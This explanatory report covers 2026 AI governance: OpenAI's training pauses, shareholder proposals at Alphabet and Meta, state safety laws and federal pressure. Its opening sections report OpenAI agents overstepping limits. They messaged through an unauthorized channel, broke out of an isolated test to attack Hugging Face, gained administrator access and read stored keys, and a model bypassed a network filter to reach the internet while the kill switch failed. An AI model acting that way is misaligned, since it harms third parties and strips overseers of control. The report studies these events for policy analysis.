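| July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | It behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed |
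| July–August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities |
| 20 September–1 October | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training reached the live internet |

In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation.

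OpenAI had missed several warnings. Its agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel since May. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

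OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the attack and the evidence about Astra. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI accepted this burden rather than use the clause about careless rivals to avoid it.

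The Preparedness Framework can explain part of the August pause, because it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level. But the April 2025 text did not specify those safeguards, so OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet updated the framework, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. It applied strict safeguards to Astra, but it had to design them under pressure, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

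In September, a model that OpenAI had restricted to a stored copy of the web found a flaw in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case, a structured argument that the training run was safe, had assumed this could not happen. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed.

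OpenAI announced in October that it would train its frontier models without any internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the wider rules. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and OpenAI continually tests the containment by having its strongest models try to break it. The company reviews each model before letting staff use it, and again before releasing it to the public. Four outside organizations, including the AI evaluation group METR, have begun working inside OpenAI to assess its models and safeguards.

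The accidents are the best explanation for the pauses. There is no public evidence that an attorney general, a court or an investor demanded them. The European Commission's inquiry into how OpenAI contains its models became public only in October, so it is more likely to have influenced the November rules than the pauses. OpenAI also had to protect itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems and read hundreds of its stored passwords and keys. Its plan to list its shares gives it a further reason to show that it controls its products.

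The pauses are better evidence of durability than anything in the oil companies' operational targets, because OpenAI delayed work on its most valuable models. But they were short and followed failures that had already embarrassed the company. They don't show whether OpenAI would stop for months over a danger that mainly threatened other people and had not yet caused harm. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the August effort looked genuine but expected its strength to depend partly on market pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI wrote the November rules and can change them.

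### The dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026, the day the third pause ended, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details.

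The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In an open letter, they warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely.

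The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigation, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly because the investigation was embarrassing. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the policies and the messages, which OpenAI has not published.

OpenAI's planned listing and the lawsuits against it give its managers reasons to control what outsiders learn, but nobody has shown that either contributed to the dismissals. The case suggests that employees' influence depends heavily on their numbers. In 2023 more than 700 of them threatened to leave together, and they reversed the board's decision within days. The three dismissed researchers could only appeal to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).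 That committee can review the company's safety practices, which could include how staff work with outside investigators. Because OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's rights, outsiders cannot tell whether it could have intervened.

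## Shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but Meta and Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, have been listed for many years. Their shareholders voted on proposals about AI every year from 2024 to 2026, but the proposals failed each time because the founders hold most of the votes.

### How unequal votes work

Most of Meta's shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls 341.8 million of the 342.4 million Class B shares. Together with a few ordinary shares, these give him 3.42 billion of Meta's 5.62 billion votes:

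3.42 ÷ 5.62 = 60.8%

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with about 13% of its shares. Like Meta, Alphabet has shares that carry ten votes each, and 45% of its shares carry no vote. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, or 52.7% together.

The founders' advantage grows at annual meetings because some other shareholders do not vote. In 2026 the founders had about 68.8% of the votes cast on an AI proposal at Meta and 60.5% at Alphabet. If they hold a fraction *f* of the votes cast and oppose a proposal, the support it needs from everyone else is:

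0.5 ÷ (1 − *f*)

To pass, a proposal that the founders oppose would need 0.5 ÷ 0.3119 = 160% of the independent vote at Meta and 0.5 ÷ 0.3953 = 126% at Alphabet, so it fails even if every independent shareholder supports it. At Alphabet, a proposal could pass if one founder supported it. It would need about 47% of the remaining votes if Page were in favour and Brin against, and about 53% if Brin were in favour and Page against. At Meta, no co-founder has enough votes to outvote Zuckerberg.

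The votes of BlackRock and other large fund managers decided Engine No. 1's 2021 campaign for seats on ExxonMobil's board. BlackRock has less than 3% of the votes at either Alphabet or Meta, and a similar campaign would fail at both companies unless a founder joined it. The newsletter writer corpgov (2026) calculates in *Meta AGM Results* that the Meta director John Elkann won only 44.6% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's in 2026, but Elkann kept his seat.

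### What investors asked for

Neither company publishes results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how independent shareholders voted. They usually assume that the founders voted all their shares against each proposal, then exclude those votes. The last column of the table gives estimates made this way.

The 2024 voting results come from the companies' official reports, Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024). Later figures come from Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) and a commentary, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The official results do not name the shareholders who filed the proposals, so some names are missing.

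| Year and company | Request | Main filer | Votes in favour | Without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Open MIC, Arjuna Capital, Ekō | 18% | 46% |
| 2024, Alphabet | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | Not named | 19% | 48% |
| 2024, Alphabet | AI principles and board oversight | Not named | 7% | 19% |
| 2024, Meta | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Open MIC, Arjuna Capital, Ekō | 17% | 54% |
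| 2024, Meta | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | Not named | 14% | 46% |
| 2025, Alphabet | Report on data used for AI | Not named | 12% | Unknown |
| 2025, Meta | Report on data used for AI | Not named | 10% | 32% |
| 2025, Meta | Report on deepfakes in child exploitation | Not named | 6% | 21% |
| 2026, Alphabet | Report on misuse of its cloud and data services, including by governments | Zevin Asset Management | 6% | 15% |
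| 2026, Alphabet | Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | 4% | 10% |
| 2026, Alphabet | Outside assessment of AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9% | 24% |
| 2026, Alphabet | Report on data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12% | 31% |
| 2026, Alphabet | Report on AI's water use | Inspire Investing | 2% | 4% |
| 2026, Meta | Report on data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10% | 33% |
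| 2026, Meta | Privacy assessment of AI chatbots | Mercy Investment Services | 7% | 21% |

The estimates depend on whose votes are excluded. The 2024 figures for Alphabet follow Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), which also excludes a few other insiders. For 2026, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes every ten-vote share, including those not owned by Page or Brin, which raises estimated independent support for the report on AI data from 31% to 38%.

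The proposals concern misinformation, privacy, advertising, misuse by customers and water use. None covers biological weapons, loss of control over AI, or either company's frontier safety framework. The two proposals on board oversight come closest, because a committee responsible for AI could also examine catastrophic risks, but the 2026 version was about human rights.

Investors may have chosen these subjects because they can cite losses that have already happened. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, cited Meta's €1.2 billion European privacy fine. Vancity listed lawsuits over false statements by Google's AI. Investors can't cite a past fine for an AI catastrophe, but large funds still have a financial reason to ask about the risk, because they own shares in almost every industry and a catastrophe would damage most of their portfolio.

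### Government use of Google's AI

The proposal on cloud and data services attracted the most attention in 2026. More than 40 investors supported it, and the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced it would vote in favour. Under the proposal, Alphabet would explain how gaps in its oversight could let customers use its products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government.

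In *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), Marcela Pinilla of Zevin said investors wanted to know whether Google could see how governments used its technology and would intervene if it found misuse. The board replied that Alphabet already had strong privacy controls and published data on government requests, but did not mention Project Nimbus. The proposal won about 15% of the votes outside the founders' control, half the share won by the less publicized proposal on AI data.

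Much of the pressure on Alphabet came from abroad, including from the Norwegian fund and from Canadian investors, who filed the proposals on board oversight and misinformation. Foreign shareholders can therefore bring their own countries' expectations to an American company, but they can't outvote Alphabet's founders.

The investors had become more worried since February 2025, when Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google had made the pledge in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its Project Maven contract expire.

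In 2025 Google replaced the pledge with a general commitment to develop AI responsibly and within the law. Its executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead. By mid-2026 Google had made a new deal with the Pentagon, and some Google DeepMind staff in London had begun organizing a union in response, as Nolan reported.

Google's weapons pledge lasted almost seven years, longer than Anthropic's pause commitment. Employees secured it while rivals such as Amazon and Microsoft were seeking a large Pentagon cloud contract, so competition for military work alone cannot explain why Google later dropped it. Shareholders did not obtain the pledge and had no vote on removing it.

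### How the safety frameworks changed

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, three weeks before Alphabet's annual meeting. The framework set "critical capability levels" for areas such as biology, cyberattacks and AI research. These are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards.

A second version of the framework appeared in February 2025, on the same day that Google removed the weapons pledge. It added recommended security levels and a way to handle models that might deceive their developers. But Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic had introduced an exception in case competitors were careless in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced one in April 2025. The three companies have very different owners, so competition is a better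 explanation for these provisions than investors' demands.

The third version, in September 2025, added coverage of models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some models that Google used only internally. But Zhu found that Google DeepMind also dropped the numerical example from its threshold for accelerating AI research.

Critics have complained that Google publishes safety information too late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company said it was meeting those commitments. It had called the March release experimental, which shows how a developer can postpone a duty by choosing what counts as a release.

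Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons if it could not reduce the risk. But a model crossed that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could conclude that its own model did not cross the threshold.

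In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers more risks, including loss of control, and commits Meta to safety reports on its most advanced models. The change seems to improve scope and transparency, but shareholders had not asked for it in any of the proposals in the table. California's safety law, which took effect that January and requires large developers to publish frameworks, is a more likely influence.

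### Whether losing votes matter

Supporters of shareholder proposals argue that a proposal can influence a company even if it is voted down. The company has to print the proposal, and its board usually responds publicly. A large vote in favor also shows directors that investors are unhappy, and it may encourage regulators or journalists to look more closely.

The 2024 votes are a good test of investor pressure because independent support was high. At Meta, the request for an annual report on AI misinformation won 53.6% of the independent vote, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. The proposal argued that Meta increasingly risked spreading false information "generated through its own products" (Fortune, 2024).

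Seven months later, shortly before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Alphabet removed the weapons pledge eight months after 46% of its independent votes were cast for the same request on misinformation and 19% for the one on AI principles. The votes did not cause or prevent these decisions.

Proposals to change the share structure had even less success. Meta kept its structure even though 84% of independent votes in 2024, and about 85% in 2026, supported giving every share one vote. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged investors to support a more modest request, that Meta publish voting results by class of share. The board opposed that too, and although the proposal won about 65% of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's, Meta still does not have to report separately how its independent shareholders voted.

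The boards' answers contain some useful facts. In 2026 Meta wrote that it trained AI on public posts and on people's conversations with its chatbots, but not on private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with the AI. However, it cited its privacy policy for the same information, so investors mainly got a convenient summary from the vote.

In October 2025, sixteen months after the vote on AI principles and board oversight, Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance. A lawsuit explains this better than the shareholder proposals do. Earlier that year, Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee to settle a case that shareholders brought over its antitrust problems. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the 2026 proposal on AI oversight with the change, but that proposal includes a complaint about what Alphabet did in October 2025, so it must have come afterwards.

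The filers also say that Alphabet used the reorganization to remove civil and human rights from the committees' written duties. The board responds that all directors oversee AI and that the new committee can consider AI risks "as needed". The lawsuit may have improved oversight of legal risk while the company made its human rights duties less explicit.

The clearest claim that a proposal changed either company's conduct comes from Andrew Behar, chief executive of the campaign group As You Sow. He says in the group's *Shareholders Call on Meta to Limit Political Disinformation Before 2024 Election* that a proposal helped persuade Meta to limit the spread of false election stories in 2020. Behar has an interest in claiming credit, and Meta was under heavy political pressure at the time. The measure was temporary and unrelated to frontier AI.

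Private talks with shareholders may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. Meta reports meeting more than 50 shareholders, who held about 40% of its shares, and lists AI among the subjects discussed. Meta does not say what the shareholders asked for or whether it changed anything as a result.

Repeated votes have not increased pressure either. Support for the report on AI data hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 at either company. At Alphabet, independent support for action on AI misinformation fell from 46% in 2024 to about 24% in 2026 (29% excluding all ten-vote shares). The later proposal asked for an outside assessment instead of an annual company report, so some investors may have found it too prescriptive. Alphabet's profit had also risen by 32% in 2025. Fund managers had given similar reasons for no longer supporting climate proposals, and they faced the same political risk if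 they challenged management.

### The 2027 proposals on AI spending

Investors have begun to ask whether AI spending will pay off. SOC Investment Group, which files proposals on labour and corporate governance, has submitted requests to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle for their 2027 meetings. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* says that none of these companies has disclosed how much revenue its AI products generate or how much they would need to generate to earn a competitive return. The proposals concern the companies' finances, although the group acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society.

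Better disclosure could encourage caution if returns look poor. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion, much of it for data centres. If investors persuaded Alphabet to build fewer data centres, it would have less computing power for training larger models. Engine No. 1 made a similar argument against ExxonMobil's spending on new oil fields.

The same disclosure could also make safety harder to defend. If Alphabet announced that it needed $40 billion a year in additional AI revenue to justify its spending, a three-month delay to a new model might put it as much as $10 billion behind, and managers would have to explain the shortfall. Investors might also question safety measures, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, that use expensive computing power. As at ExxonMobil, an argument based on returns would become less persuasive once the investment became profitable.

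The SEC's plan to abolish Rule 14a-8 could keep shareholder proposals off the ballot, and the founders can defeat any that reach it. The founders have less control over whether investors buy new shares. On 1 June 2026, Alphabet (2026) announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure by selling shares. The sale was expected to reduce the voting power of the ten-vote shares only from 58.9% to 58.8%, so buyers would gain almost no influence over how Alphabet used the money. Investors could still refuse to buy or demand a lower price, which would make Alphabet's expansion more expensive.

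## American state safety laws and federal pressure on developers

Alphabet's and Meta's founders can outvote their other shareholders, but they still have to obey state law. California and New York have passed laws that require large frontier AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The federal government has mostly pushed the other way, trying to override state AI laws and punishing Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on military use.

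### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

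The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

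A large developer must cover ten subjects in its framework, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of internal use.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Most incidents count only if they cause serious harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even without such harm, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

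These definitions left out the best-known incident of 2026. OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because the attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. KQED adds that the law excludes safety evaluations, but this exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it would also have to show that they materially increased catastrophic risk.

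SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so it might not have helped Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

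Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the safety duties. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A thousand maximum fines would total $1 billion, less than the $2.7 billion it might lose in a three-month pause. The law therefore relies heavily on the publicity a violation would attract.

### New York's version

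Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators replaced much of the text with language from California's law, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

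The table draws on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers and models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | The same, but it must describe their methods "in detail" |
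| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None in the act |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee to fund the regulator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
| General power to write detailed rules | None | Department of Financial Services |

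The rule-making power could be the most important difference. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to demand more specific frameworks, whereas New York's regulator may be able to do some of this by regulation. Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*). But the office's first full-time hire was reported in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect, so the office may struggle to check what companies with thousands of engineers tell it.

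New York opened its register for developers in November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

### The company still writes the promise

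Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework faced only bad publicity. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can take it to court. However, the developer still chooses its thresholds and safeguards, and it can change them. If a change is material, the developer must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, but the state has no power to reject the change, even if the justification is weak.

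Suppose one developer promises not to release a dangerous model until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards for 30 days, while another promises "appropriate review". Both release such a model after 12 days. The first has broken the law but the second probably has not, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the vaguer wording.

Developers have already reacted in a way that fits this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. It explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their transparency practices. Just over two months later, it openly dropped its pause commitment. That commitment was in the voluntary policy, so the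 change did not depend on the document Anthropic had written for regulators.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its own document for regulators, which omits its commitment to stop developing a model at the critical level. But the document does include the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of control, which OpenAI's voluntary framework does not treat as separate categories with thresholds.

SB 53 limits this strategy in two ways. It defines a framework by its content, so California could argue that a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk counts as one, whatever the company calls it. It also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that advertised a voluntary safeguard it did not use could break the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Neither limit would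 stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise.

The law probably gives companies an incentive to make modest promises, although low fines keep that incentive small. It does more to make promises last when a company has already made a specific one and would rather ignore it than withdraw it publicly.

A law can avoid the problem by setting the minimum itself. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought regulating only the largest models could create a false sense of security. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and measures to prevent incidents like OpenAI's in July. The bill's critics could reply that legislators know less than developers about which safeguards work, and that a fixed rule would soon be out of date.

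### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law.

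In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations. OpenAI had promised in its new document for regulators to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and pointed to its evaluations under the older Preparedness Framework.

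The September accusation is easy to check because OpenAI had made a specific promise. OpenAI's best defence is that it assessed the same dangers under another name, but this defence is weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. If California proved all three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's older laws on unfair competition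 and public nuisance, rather than SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments, but ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld details from investigators. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

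The older laws could give the state much stronger remedies than SB 53 does. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework. The nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what a developer has promised, so a developer could not avoid it by promising less. But nuisance law is vague, and OpenAI can argue that a judge should not design safety rules for a whole industry. The Dutch appeal judges had a similar difficulty when they tried to turn Shell's general duty to cut emissions into a specific percentage.

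Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an inquiry into several developers.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but has since asked California for a stricter law. In August 2026 it proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The rule would cover the period in which OpenAI's own agents escaped. OpenAI had already paid for much of this monitoring, so the rule would mainly raise its competitors' costs. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company,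 warned that the expense could form a "moat" around established developers, but also thought the protections might be necessary.

### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed federal agencies to challenge laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration needed the courts or Congress to act. But the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules.

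In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because the work crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. This is the best case for preemption, where federal law overrides state law. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set national policy without the consent of voters elsewhere.

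The states' best reply is that there is little federal law to replace theirs. Davis Polk noted in 2026 that no federal standard for reporting AI incidents existed, and the White House accord that developers signed in September is voluntary. General federal laws, such as those on deceptive business practices and computer crime, apply to frontier developers but don't require them to publish or follow a safety framework. The complaint that state rules conflict is also weaker for frontier safety, since New York copied much of California's law.

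Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. The threat of federal action may have encouraged her to bring the bill closer to California's law, but she gave other reasons, and many of her objections concerned its wording. Both states continued despite the order. California sued OpenAI and New York opened its register eleven months later.

Anthropic wants a federal law but does not want Congress to override state laws before passing one. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that AI progress "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It has since argued that Congress should override state laws only on subjects covered by a federal system at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal.

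SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law would therefore have given Anthropic little help in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

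Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He accepted that the government, rather than a company, makes military decisions.

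The department's best argument was also about who should decide. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily change a private company's terms of use. A supplier that applies its own rules might also dispute a use during an operation. Officials said they had no intention of using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that existing law and policy already limited both.

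These arguments could justify ending the contract and buying from another company, but they do not easily justify the steps taken on 27 February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses this designation against suppliers that an adversary could exploit for sabotage or spying. It also threatened Anthropic's sales to other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

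Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. Anthropic could then work with other agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling finally decided whether the designation was lawful.

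This is the clearest case of a home government pressing a developer to abandon a commitment, and Anthropic kept the commitment even when doing so became expensive. It dropped its pause commitment in the same week, so political pressure cannot explain both decisions. The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, while a long pause would have threatened most of the company's revenue. The restrictions also gave customers and employees a reason to admire Anthropic, and they did not slow model development.

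The government's threats went well beyond one contract, so Anthropic took a serious risk. But its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, which suggests the designation did not drive away most of its customers. A smaller developer that depended on government work might have had to give in. OpenAI's agreement also shows that one company's commitment has limited effect, since the Pentagon could look for the same capabilities elsewhere.

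### The proposals to pace AI development

By the summer of 2026, some of the strongest calls for federal rules were coming from inside the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Appealing to the government made sense because persuading one company to slow down may only help its competitors, and governments could not enforce a slowdown without ways to check that everyone was complying.

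In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk backed the call. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November and set out possible legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

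The proposal addresses Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment, because the company's American rivals would have to follow the same rules. Unlike SB 53, it would also put the decision to stop beyond the company's control. The rival executives' support is weaker evidence of commitment, because they endorsed a slowdown that would require nothing of them until governments acted.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different way to set the pace. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A single number would be harder to reinterpret than the thresholds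 in most safety frameworks. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

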